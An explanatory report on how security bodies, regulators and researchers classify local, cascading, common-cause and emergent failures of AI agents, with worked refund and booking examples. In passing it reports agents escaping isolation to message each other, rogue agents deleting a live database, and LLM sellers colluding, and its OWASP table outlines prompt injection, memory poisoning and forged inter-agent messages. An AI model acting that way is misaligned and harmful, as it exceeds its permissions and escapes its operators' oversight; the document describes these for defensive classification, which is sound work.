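# How risk frameworks classify local and systemic failures of AI agents

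## AI agents, failures and risk frameworks: the basics

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the result, with limited human intervention. Companies use agents to write software, process documents, answer customers and book travel. Some agent failures are local, meaning that their cause and effects stay within one agent or component and an engineer can repair them there. For example, an agent might misread an invoice and enter the wrong sum, and correcting that one agent fixes the problem.

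Other failures are systemic, and these follow several patterns. In a cascade, a fault in one agent or component causes others to fail. In a common-cause failure, many agents fail together because they share a model, tool, supplier or update. In an emergent failure, interaction between agents causes harm that nobody can trace to a fault in any one of them.

Security bodies, governments, companies and researchers have published frameworks that sort AI agent failures and recommend defences. These frameworks do not share a vocabulary, and "systemic" is the word most likely to mislead readers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic risks" for the effects of AI on labour markets and human autonomy. These harms to society at large can occur without any agent failing.

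### What an agent consists of

Most current discussion concerns agents that run on a large language model (LLM), a model that takes text as input and generates text in reply. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, describes the work of such an agent as a loop. The model first produces a plan for making progress on the task. Software around the model then carries out an action, such as running a command or searching the web. The outcome goes back to the model as new input, and the loop repeats, so the agent can try a second approach when the first one fails. The report does not count a single prompt or a fixed sequence of model calls as an agent, because neither has such a loop. It also warns against reading too much into verbs such as "plans", which here means that the agent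 produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person.

An AI agent includes software besides the model. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop the harness. It turns the model's output into actions and may include checkpoints where a person has to approve the next step. Other software, the scaffold, supplies tools, which let the agent act on files, databases or other programs, and memory, which carries information from one step to later ones.

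Permissions determine what those tools can access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can access everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person using it. The extra permission enlarges the bot's blast radius (the set of systems, data and people that one failure can reach), even if nothing is wrong with its model.

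Anyone classifying a failure has to ask which part of the system it came from. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group tells the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Classifying this as "model error" will probably send the repair to the wrong team, since the permissions allowed anyone who could reach the agent to have the logs deleted.

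### How agents become linked

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which this happens, and "substrate" for the shared medium that makes a link possible, such as a network, a protocol or a file system.

The most visible links between agents are messages, which contain free text or structured data. Agents can also interact through shared files, which are easier to overlook. For example, one employee's assistant may edit a calendar or codebase that a colleague's assistant reads an hour later, although nobody designed the two to interact. Delegation is a stronger link, because the receiving agent tends to treat the request as one that a person has sanctioned. An agent may delegate a subtask to an existing agent or to new ones it starts, usually called sub-agents. Each running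 copy counts as a separate agent, even if all the copies come from one specification, because each holds its own context.

Common suppliers can also tie agents together. Two agents that never communicate may still run on the same model, call the same third-party tool or receive the same faulty update. This is a shared dependency rather than a link, so a diagram of which agents communicate will not show it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that adds a second agent to check the first may therefore get a less independent check than it expects, especially if both run on the same model.

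Links between agents also cross company lines, sometimes without the company noticing. For example, a customer may use their own agent to contact a firm's customer-service agent, which the firm may regard as a single agent that talks to people. The firm then controls only one of the two agents in the exchange. The assessor has to decide where to draw the system boundary, which defines what counts as the system being assessed. A boundary around only the firm's agent leaves out half of the interaction.

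### From risk factor to consequence

Reid and colleagues trace failures along a causal chain, and one of their examples shows every step. A contractor asks the company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference the following week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request, as an ordinary sentence, to a second agent that makes bookings. The sentence accurately restates the request but omits the departure airport and the fare class. To fill the gaps, the booking agent assumes, as is usually true, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

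A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. Here, the company lets agents hand over work in free text, which it could have done for a long time without trouble. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail. In this case, communication fails because the sender omits something and the receiver fills it in instead of asking for it. The consequence is the resulting harm, which here is an unusable ticket and a needlessly expensive fare.

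Controls act at different points on the chain. A prevention control stops a risk factor from causing a failure. For example, if the chatbot has to complete a form with a field for the departure airport, the booking agent can stop when that field is empty and ask the chatbot to fill it in. A recovery control detects a failure that is already under way or limits its harm. Examples include a cancellation window and a log of what the booking agent received and what it inferred, which staff could use to find where the wrong airport came from. Assurance checks the controls rather than the agents. For example, a tester submits incomplete requests and confirms that no booking goes through. Reid and colleagues add a class of foundational controls, such as agent identities and shared records, that the other controls rely on.

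The relations between these elements are many-to-many. Free-text handoffs can also let a wrong answer pass down a chain of agents or let private information leak, and the same form would help against more than one of these failures. A long list of risk factors therefore doesn't show how many failures a system has had. "All our agents use one model" is a risk factor, which belongs in the first column of a risk register, and it becomes a common-cause failure only when the agents fail together. The failure mode also doesn't determine how much protection is justified. Even where the mechanism is identical, an error rate that is tolerable for booking flights may be unacceptable for approving payments.

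### What a risk framework is for

A risk framework gives the people who build, buy and inspect AI agents a common set of terms and steps. It makes two assessors more likely to record the same incident in the same way, and it lets a team check its plans against dangers others have already encountered. The term "risk framework" covers documents with quite different purposes.

A ranked list of risks puts first those its compilers consider most pressing. It helps a team decide where to begin, but its entries may overlap, and it may omit the risk that matters most in a given deployment. A taxonomy is a set of named categories with rules for what belongs in each, so it should be judged by whether different people put the same case in the same category. A catalogue of controls lists defences, but a company that adopts them all may still have no name for a failure it has suffered. A binding rule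 creates a duty that a regulator or court can enforce, and its definitions determine who is answerable, even where engineers would draw the line elsewhere. Documents often mix these functions. For example, the six agencies' guidance both groups risks and recommends practices.

Four kinds of publisher recur in this field:

- The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes ranked lists, including a Top 10 for agentic applications, which have no legal force.
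- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that organisations adopt voluntarily.
- MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems, which nobody has a general legal duty to use.
- National cyber security agencies such as the Australian Signals Directorate issue advice; their joint guidance on agents consists of recommendations, with a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice.

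The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is law. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management initiatives were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. A voluntary document can also become binding in other ways, for instance when a customer writes it into a contract. An auditor should therefore establish which obligations apply before treating a departure from a framework as a breach.

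### How organisations deploy agents in 2026

How often systemic failures can arise depends on how many agents are in use and how many of them are linked. The first number is easier to find. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of US firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Agents have spread furthest in large companies. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion that were scaling agents in one or more functions rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller organisations stayed at about 22%. Use within any one function remains low. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports figures from the same survey of 12% for IT, the highest for any function, and 3% for manufacturing.

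These figures count organisations with agents but do not show whether the agents work together. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies on that question, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups selling agents. They found two main patterns. Agents inside companies help staff with work that a person or a program can check, such as code and research. Customer-facing agents do narrow, high-volume jobs under strict guardrails. Where several of these take part, one usually hands the whole case to the next, so often only one is active at a time. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare, and the researchers had yet to see a company connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. They noted an exception for programming tools, which start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel.

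That exception has become large. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature that lets the company's coding agent run tens to hundreds of sub-agents in one session. The feature is now generally available and on by default in most paid plans. In the showcase project, hundreds of agents helped translate about 750,000 lines of the software tool Bun from one programming language to another in eleven days, with two reviewers on each file. In research, *Agensh* (2026) ran up to 1,024 agents on a single software task with a six-hour limit. One agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51% and 1,024 passed 55%. The larger teams scored higher, though the last eightfold increase in agents added only about four percentage points.

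None of this shows how many organisations run such teams, and some engineering advice is against them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends a single agent, partly because of cost, unless parallel exploration clearly beats working in sequence. It also found that production systems generally coordinate their sub-agents inside one running program, and that only one of the eleven had adopted A2A, a protocol for communication between separate agents. The Australian finding therefore still looks sound for coordination across departments and companies. It would now be misleading as a description of software development, where a user can get a large team of agents by switching on a setting.

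Agents may often be linked even when few are designed to coordinate. On one research computing cluster, *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found that agents made up 19.5% of the observed users and submitted 55.8% of the jobs. These agents came from several suppliers and shared the same machines. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be separate found a way to exchange messages through shared infrastructure, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

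Companies may be growing more cautious about letting agents act unsupervised. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a trade survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% either let some changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered. Most respondents in August were still willing to let some changes through without a human reviewer, who is often the person who would have stopped an error before it reached the next system.

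### Why repairing one agent may not prevent a recurrence

Neither agent was clearly defective in the case of the misbooked flight, and the lasting repair is at the handoff between them. Instructing the booking agent always to check the departure airport would prevent the same mistake, but the chatbot would still send free-text requests. The next omission might be the fare class, or a detail in a leave request sent to a different agent. If an incident report names only the booking agent, its readers have no reason to examine the handoff.

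The six cyber security agencies describe a more costly case, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker is using a trusted identity. Removing the tool ends the incident but leaves the excessive access and unchecked reliance in place for the next attacker, which is why the agencies consider analysis of single components insufficient for these systems. Local repairs can also fail because of shared dependencies. If the flaw is in the model, it returns when the agent is restarted or replaced with another copy.

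Conversely, a company that treats every error as systemic may rebuild its handoffs and change suppliers when it only needed to withdraw one permission from a calendar bot.

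## How to tell a systemic failure from a local one

How a failure arose determines whether to withdraw one permission or redesign the links between agents. Five questions are usually enough to find out how it arose. It helps to define "systemic" first, because readers who understand the word differently from the assessor will misread the answers.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

In cyber security guidance, "systemic" describes failures that spread within one deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies count cascading failures among the systemic risks of agents, because unexpected behaviour in one component "can propagate across subsequent steps and affect the entire system". In one of their scenarios, planning, retrieval and execution agents pass tasks to each other with little validation. A small flaw in the orchestration software, which coordinates their work,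 makes them replan and hand over tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output that others accept, and one selects a malicious tool that compromises a neighbouring agent. The agencies write that the damage emerges "not from a single bug" but from the interconnected structure. It still begins with an identifiable flaw, so "cascade" describes it better than "emergent failure".

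Financial authorities define systemic risk more strictly. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) for the G20 governments. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is "caused by an impairment of all or parts of the financial system" and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy". Both conditions must hold, so a fall in asset prices that only leaves people poorer does not qualify, but one that weakens banks until they cut lending does. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this thinking to agents, treating one agent as a model-risk problem and a fleet of agents on the same foundation model as a financial-stability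 problem, because the whole fleet may fail together.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act limits "systemic risk" to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to "be propagated at scale across the value chain". Karathanasis argues in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* that "high-impact" and "significant impact" are easily confused and leave it unclear whether the risk lies in the model or in its effects.

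The EU AI Act's term "systemic risk" fits agent failures poorly. According to the European Commission, the Act does not define "AI agent", although its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents too. A cascade among hundreds of agents built on a modest model would not meet the definition of systemic risk, yet a leading model could meet it before any agent had failed.

Researchers who study AI agents have not agreed on what "systemic" means either. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) separates unintended behaviour inside a system of agents, which usually causes what the paper calls technical risks, from the impact on the world outside, and counts only the outside impact as systemic. A cascade that never leaves a company's servers is therefore systemic in the agencies' sense but not in the paper's. The five questions follow the engineering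 sense, so they cover how a failure arose and spread, and damage to society is assessed separately.

### The five questions

1. Where did the fault arise, and where did the harm land?
2. Did the fault cross from one agent to another?
3. Would repairing one agent have prevented the failure?
4. Could the same cause strike other agents at the same time?
5. Can one operator stop it?

The question about origin and harm establishes where a failure began and where it caused harm. The failure has spread only if other agents or components also began to fail. Harm to the person the agent was serving does not count as spread, because otherwise hardly any failure that mattered would be local.

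If several agents failed, the assessor checks whether something faulty passed between them, such as a false statement, a malicious instruction or a flood of requests. If it did, the failure is a cascade. Contact alone isn't enough to show this, because agents exchange messages all the time.

If several agents failed without passing anything to each other, the assessor looks for a shared defect, which would make the failure common-cause. The assessor should interpret "could" in the fourth question carefully. If one agent has failed and fifty others run on the same flawed model, the failure is still local, but the assessor should also record the shared model as a risk factor because the other fifty may fail later.

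The remaining pattern is emergent failure, in which agents cause harm by interacting even though each one did what its operator specified. If none of these patterns fits, and engineers can repair the fault where it arose, the failure is local. The patterns can also combine. For example, a faulty update may hit many companies at once and then set off a cascade inside each.

Whether one operator can stop the failure shows who has to be involved in the response, though it does not help to choose among the four kinds. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations operate under agreed rules, or agents meet in an open environment where nobody has authority over all of them. Companies can misjudge which situation they are in, for instance by overlooking agents their customers use.

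### Testing whether one repair would have been enough

The repair question is the hardest of the five, and researchers have formalized it. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step at which correcting a single action would have prevented the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) expresses the same idea in symbols. Let Z(τ) equal 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τᵢ be the run that results from correcting the action at step i and letting the rest unfold from there. Step i is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τᵢ) = 0. If several steps pass this test, researchers pick the earliest by convention.

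Another convention can attribute the failure to a different agent. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it, the earliest-step rule attributes the failure to the first agent, because correcting the invention would have prevented the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the check failed. The two rules disagree about which agent was responsible, but under both, a false statement passed from one agent to another, so it is safer to label the failure a "cascade" than to name a responsible agent.

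Engineers can sometimes test by experiment whether a failure is local or systemic. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that reruns a failed job after having the agent redo one step, then measures how much the spread of outcomes shifts. It also estimates how much each step contributed when several causes interact. Redoing a step doesn't necessarily correct it, so if the agent makes the same mistake on every attempt, the outcomes will change little even if that mistake caused the failure. Xia and colleagues add that replays can give unstable results, because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and handoffs.

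These methods also tend to assume that a decisive step exists. When no single correction would prevent the failure, *DCFA* (2026) selects the interaction whose correction would reduce it most. This helps with debugging, but it means the method names an interaction even when the failure is emergent. Reid and colleagues call such cases diffuse causation, meaning that many individually reasonable actions together produced the harm and only the whole group of agents can be held responsible. Before accepting a tool's result, an assessor should check whether the named agent broke any instruction. If it did not, changing its behaviour might still have prevented the harm, but that would be a redesign rather than a repair. Without this distinction, almost no failure would count as emergent, because some agent could nearly always have acted differently.

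Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether a failure was systemic or local. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures in an older benchmark and judged that in at least 21%, developers could not reliably locate the fault from the agents' outputs alone. On their own collection of 220 failures, an automated method with complete records identified the right component 65.9% of the time but the right step only 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy on the step fell to about 17%. The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but they would still need the missing inputs.

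### One refund agent, four outcomes

A hypothetical retailer uses twelve AI agents to handle refunds. Its policy is to give store credit, not cash, for items bought in a sale. One agent misreads the policy and pays a customer $80 in cash. The other eleven apply the policy correctly, and so does the same agent on its next case. Small changes to this example produce all four outcomes.

| Question | Agent misreads the policy once | Agent writes the error to shared memory | 300 firms receive a faulty model update | Two pricing agents push up a price |
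|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the fault arise, and where did the harm land? | In one agent; with one purchase | In one agent; across all twelve agents' refunds | In the supplier's model; at 300 firms | In no single agent; with buyers |
| Did the fault cross between agents? | No | Yes, through the memory | No | No, though each agent reacted to the other |
| Would repairing one agent have prevented it? | Yes | Yes, but only before the error entered the memory | No | No agent was defective |
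| Could the same cause strike others at the same time? | No | Yes, once the error is in the memory | Yes | Yes, wherever similar rules meet |
| Can one operator stop it? | Yes, the retailer | Yes, the retailer | Only the supplier can stop it everywhere | Yes, either seller, by changing its rules |
| Outcome | Local | Cascade | Common-cause | Emergent |

In the cascade, the agent saves its misreading as a note, "sale items: refund in cash", in a memory that all twelve agents consult. The other eleven start to refund sale items in cash too. Retraining the agent that wrote the note no longer helps, because the other agents still read the note and the retrained agent may read it too. The retailer has to delete the note, find the refunds that relied on it and decide who may write to the memory.

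This case resembles a common-cause failure because all twelve agents share the memory. It isn't one because the error began in one agent and reached the others through the memory. If an employee had typed the wrong policy into the memory, the twelve agents would have failed from a common cause, since no agent would have passed the error to the others.

The faulty update can cause failures at many firms without any link between them. Three hundred firms, most of which have never dealt with each other, use the same model, and after the update it treats "store credit" as "refund to card". A firm can switch off its own agent, but the other 299 keep paying refunds to cards until they do the same or the supplier withdraws the update. Shared information can have a similar effect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which more LLM-based trading agents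 brought prices closer to the true value, but this benefit disappeared when the agents relied on the same information. Shared mistakes don't cancel out across a large market as independent ones do, and in some runs the market became less stable than a market of uninformed traders.

For the emergent case, suppose the retailer's pricing agent always sets its price 5% above a rival's, because the retailer delivers faster. The rival's agent always sets its price 2% below the retailer's. Each round multiplies the price by 1.05 × 0.98, or 1.029, so an item that starts at $50 costs about $99 after 24 rounds. Neither rule is harmful alone, because against a competitor with a fixed price, the retailer's price would stay 5% above it and the rival's would stay 2% below.

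LLM agents can reach comparable results without a formula. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports an experiment in simulated markets where sellers chose how much to produce. With no special governance, 50% of 90 runs ended in severe collusion. Instructing the sellers through a fixed written constitution lowered the figure only to 44.4%, while changing their environment through a system of public rules lowered it to 5.6%.

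A traffic simulation in *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) produced an emergent failure without any competition. LLM-driven cars made cautious, individually sensible speed adjustments at different moments, which closed the gaps between cars and led to stop-and-go waves. The cars' average target speeds differed by only 0.04 metres per second, so differences in target speed did not cause the waves. But a conventional safety layer in the cars amplified the adjustments, so an assessor would have to check that this layer worked as specified before ruling out a common cause.

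### Why cause, event and impact need separate entries

Many incident forms have a single box for the type of failure. For the shared-memory case, one employee might write "misread policy", another "unauthorised refunds" and a third "financial loss". All three would be right, but nobody could use a year of such entries to count failures by type.

*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) proposes recording an incident's cause, event and impact separately. The cause is the weakness or trigger that starts the sequence, the event is what the agent wrongly did or failed to do, and the impact is the business consequence. An incident may have several causes and impacts, but only one primary event, to avoid double counting. In one example, a customer exploits weak identity checks to obtain a large refund. The cause is abuse of identity and privilege, the event is external fraud, and the impact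 is the lost money.

Separating causes from events helps in choosing defences. A wrongful refund can follow from a misread policy, a fraudster or a faulty update, and a limit on how much an agent may pay out reduces the loss in all three cases. A company that files these incidents under three different causes may never notice that one control would cover them all. Politano also assigns responsibility for causes to engineers and security staff, and responsibility for events to the business units that use the agents.

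The entries sometimes depend on each other more than the scheme implies. Politano distinguishes "unauthorized execution" from "autonomous policy violation" by whether an outsider manipulated the agent. Such manipulation is part of the cause, so the assessor cannot complete the event entry until the investigation has made some progress.

"Local", "cascade", "common-cause" and "emergent" describe the path from cause to event, which none of the three entries covers. The record therefore needs a fourth entry for the path, including the number of agents that failed. The cause does not distinguish the local case from the cascade, because the same misreading led to both. A single primary event would not distinguish them either, since "wrongful refund" could describe a failure by one agent or by twelve.

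Severity is a measure of impact, and it varies independently of the path a failure takes. If the only agent that handles a hospital ward's prescriptions enters ten times the correct dose, a patient may die even though the fault stayed within that agent. If an update makes the agents of 300 firms send customers a New Year greeting in June, the failure is common-cause but almost harmless. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, regardless of how many agents are involved.

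Financial authorities would not accept the June greeting as a systemic event, because their definition requires serious consequences for the economy. A central banker would therefore find the statement "this was systemic but minor" contradictory, although it makes sense to an engineer. The definition used by Darius and colleagues likewise requires significant impairment of a system or possible serious damage to society.

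### Does the answer depend on where the system ends?

A critic could say that the whole classification depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as one component. The engineer who maintains the twelve refund agents sees a multi-agent system through which a fault spread, while the retailer's board may see a local failure of one product, "the refund service", caused by a defect in its memory.

The line between local and systemic failures can also be drawn inside a single agent. Chen and colleagues apply their method to a coding tool that has only one agent by treating its planning, coordination and tool-use modules as separate components. An error that passes from the planning module to the tool-use module then looks like a small cascade, even though most people would say that one agent made a mistake.

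The objection matters most for common-cause failures. When a supplier runs the model behind a company's agent, Reid and colleagues treat the company and the supplier as joint deployers of one agent. This makes sense for deciding who governs the agent, but if each of the 300 firms draws its system boundary this way, the faulty update lies inside every boundary. Each firm can then truthfully report a local failure, and a regulator receives 300 separate reports with nothing to link them to the same event.

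A label is therefore incomplete without a stated boundary, but it is not arbitrary. Once the assessor has defined the agent and the system, whether an error passed through the shared memory is a matter of fact. The larger problem is that an organisation may prefer the boundary that makes it look best. Assessors can guard against this by answering the questions twice, once for the individual agent and once for the widest system the evidence covers, including suppliers and outside agents. If the two labels differ, the report should include both.

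### Is spread only a matter of degree?

Another criticism is that there is no natural point at which a local failure becomes systemic, since an error can spread to any number of other agents. The IMF, BIS and FSB took this view of financial institutions, concluding that systemic importance "does not lend itself to binary outcomes" and recommending that it be scored along a range. Systemic importance also changes with circumstances, since a minor firm's failure can start a panic when the economy is already weak. The three bodies warned that a sharp line could cause authorities to overlook threats that fall below it, and that overly specific criteria would encourage firms to game them.

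The same holds for agents to some extent. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly one evaluating agent's preferences influenced another's. The average coefficients lay between 0.143 and 0.304, and in a chain of agents any value below 1 means the influence fades at each step. But when all three agents in the experiment could influence each other directly, their preferences became more concentrated. Each average comes from only two runs, so the numbers are rough. They suggest that the arrangement of the links can determine whether a weak influence fades or grows, so the number of agents reached so far is a poor guide to what will happen next.

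However, the objection applies mainly to the line between local and systemic failures. An error that came from a neighbouring agent differs in kind from one that came from a shared supplier, and the source determines where the repair must be made. For example, twelve agents that fail because of a shared note need a different remedy from twelve that fail because of an update.

The objection would be weaker still if researchers could find the point at which interacting agents become collectively unstable. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) calls this point the Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon and defines it as the boundary beyond which the collective behaviour of interacting models "becomes unstable even if every individual model remains aligned", meaning that each still behaves as intended. Past this boundary, correcting individual agents no longer restores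 the system, so the answer to the repair question becomes no.

Bisconti and colleagues propose three conditions that influence where the Horizon lies, together with ways to observe them:

- Interaction topology is the pattern of links between agents. One indicator is contagion velocity, the time an error takes to reach half of the agents.
- Cognitive opacity is the extent to which people cannot follow the agents' reasoning and messages. The indicator is the share of outputs whose rationale nobody can reconstruct from the logs.
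- Objective divergence is the extent to which the agents' goals drift apart. The indicator compares the original goals with the agents' behaviour after long interaction.

The Horizon has been defined but not yet measured. Bisconti and colleagues call their framework conceptual and leave its validation to later experiments. They give no values at which a system would cross the Horizon and no formula for combining the three conditions. A later paper from the same group, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), restates the concept and again calls the indicators preliminary. The group's market experiment measured collusion, one of the outcomes expected beyond the Horizon, but it compared ways of governing the agents and did not look for a threshold. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) applies the three conditions to financial markets, also without measuring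 them.

The closest measurement comes from *WolfSociety* (2026), which estimates how many harmful agents it takes to make a simulated financial society collapse and how that number changes with the society's size. The experiment shows that researchers can look for thresholds in populations of agents, but it does not locate the Horizon, because it introduces harmful agents on purpose and the Horizon concerns agents that each behave well. An auditor can monitor the proposed indicators but has no basis for certifying that a system is on the safe side of the Horizon.

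### Recording several answers instead of one label

The usual reply to both criticisms is that assessors should state the boundary and record several dimensions of a failure, not one label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence of disagreement between experts. Three specialists marked the faulty steps in 289 records of agent runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases, often for good reasons. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept it starting by writing code. The researchers kept every answer and ranked each step by the share of specialists who had marked it, so that engineers could begin with the faults all three had seen.

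Clear rules seem to reduce such disagreement. Chen and colleagues, who used a definition that takes each agent's role into account, reported agreement of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Most of their records came from the same two agent systems and sets of tasks as those of In and colleagues, who had deliberately given their specialists no guidance on which view to take. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies measured agreement differently. A rule can also produce agreement by excluding a reasonable second opinion.

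A fuller record takes longer to complete and lets an undecided assessor avoid choosing a label. Managers and regulators also need totals, which is why Politano insists on one primary event. An assessor can keep the fuller record and still supply totals by recording the boundary and the five answers first, then deriving a headline label from them by a published rule. For the shared-memory case, the entry might read: "Boundary: the retailer's twelve refund agents. Error began in one agent and reached eleven through shared memory. Retailer can stop it alone. Cascade." Someone who later needs a wider boundary can work out a new label from those answers, but not from a file that contains only the word "cascade".

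## The categories used by security bodies and companies

After recording how a failure arose and spread, an assessor will usually want to classify it under categories that other organisations also use. The best-known categories come from OWASP, the national cyber security agencies, Microsoft, NIST and MITRE. Most are designed to list weaknesses that a defender can find and fix, rather than to sort failures by how they spread. Cascades, common-cause failures and emergent failures therefore appear in different places in each framework, and are sometimes missing.

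### OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released its ranked list in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies contributed over more than a year, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. The entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by one of the list's leaders, gives a short definition and an example of each entry. The table below condenses them.

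| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Attackers change an agent's goals through text it reads | A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send old attachments to an outsider |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses legitimate tools harmfully | Told to "clean old items", an agent deletes valid records |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent gains more authority than it should have | A powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent, which deletes a code repository |
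| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An agent trusts an external component that alters its behaviour | A tool's output suggests extra actions, and the agent performs them |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent generates or runs unsafe code | A web page tells an agent to download and run a script |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory steers later behaviour | Planted text causes wrong answers weeks later |
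| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | A fake agent with a copied description receives other agents' instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads across linked agents | A false alarm makes defence agents shut down a network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust an agent's output too much | An assistant wrongly calls a payment safe, and an employee approves it |
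| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts as an insider threat | An agent invents a maintenance task and deletes a live database |

Most OWASP entries identify where a failure starts, such as a poisoned memory, an untrustworthy tool or a credential in the wrong hands. ASI02 and ASI05 name the harmful action, which a single agent can commit. ASI08 is the only entry that mainly describes the path from cause to event. In the OWASP wording that Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI* quotes, it covers "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", with "measurable fan-out or systemic impact beyond the original breach".

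An ASI08 label does not identify the cause of a failure. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for a coordinated attack, other agents accept the alert and start automated responses, and the organisation cuts off its own services. The detection agent may have generated the false alert on its own, or an attacker may have planted it. Both cases count as ASI08, but the first calls for a more reliable detector and the second for protection against malicious input. An incident report that uses ASI08 therefore needs a second code or a sentence about the cause.

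ASI08 also had less public evidence behind it than several other entries when OWASP published the list. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, names an incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries, but none for ASI07 or ASI08, the two that depend most on links between agents. This fits Reid and colleagues' finding that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. The lack of examples shows that OWASP's contributors had fewer well-known cases to learn from, but not that cascades are unlikely.

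OWASP's list has no separate entry for common-cause failures. A supplier's faulty update appears to fall under ASI04, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue that applies OWASP's codes to recorded incidents, limits that code to components that are hostile, compromised or tampered with. The update that made 300 firms' agents refund cash was an honest mistake, so it would not qualify. It might fall under ASI08, which the Registry applies to faults that spread across "a fleet", although no agent passed anything to another. The Registry also applies ASI08 to faults that spread across sessions, so one agent that carries its own error into the next conversation could count as a cascading failure, even though that failure is local by the tests in the previous section.

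Emergent failures are harder still to place, because ASI08 describes failures that begin with a fault. Adversa AI, a security company, illustrates the problem with an invented example in which one firm uses two agents. The pricing agent raises prices when stock is low, and the inventory agent orders less when prices are high. The pricing agent misreads 1,100 units as 1,000 and raises the price from $100 to $103. The inventory agent takes the higher price as a sign of falling demand and cuts its order by 5%, so stock actually falls and the price rises again. After ten rounds, the price is $298 and orders are down by 76%.

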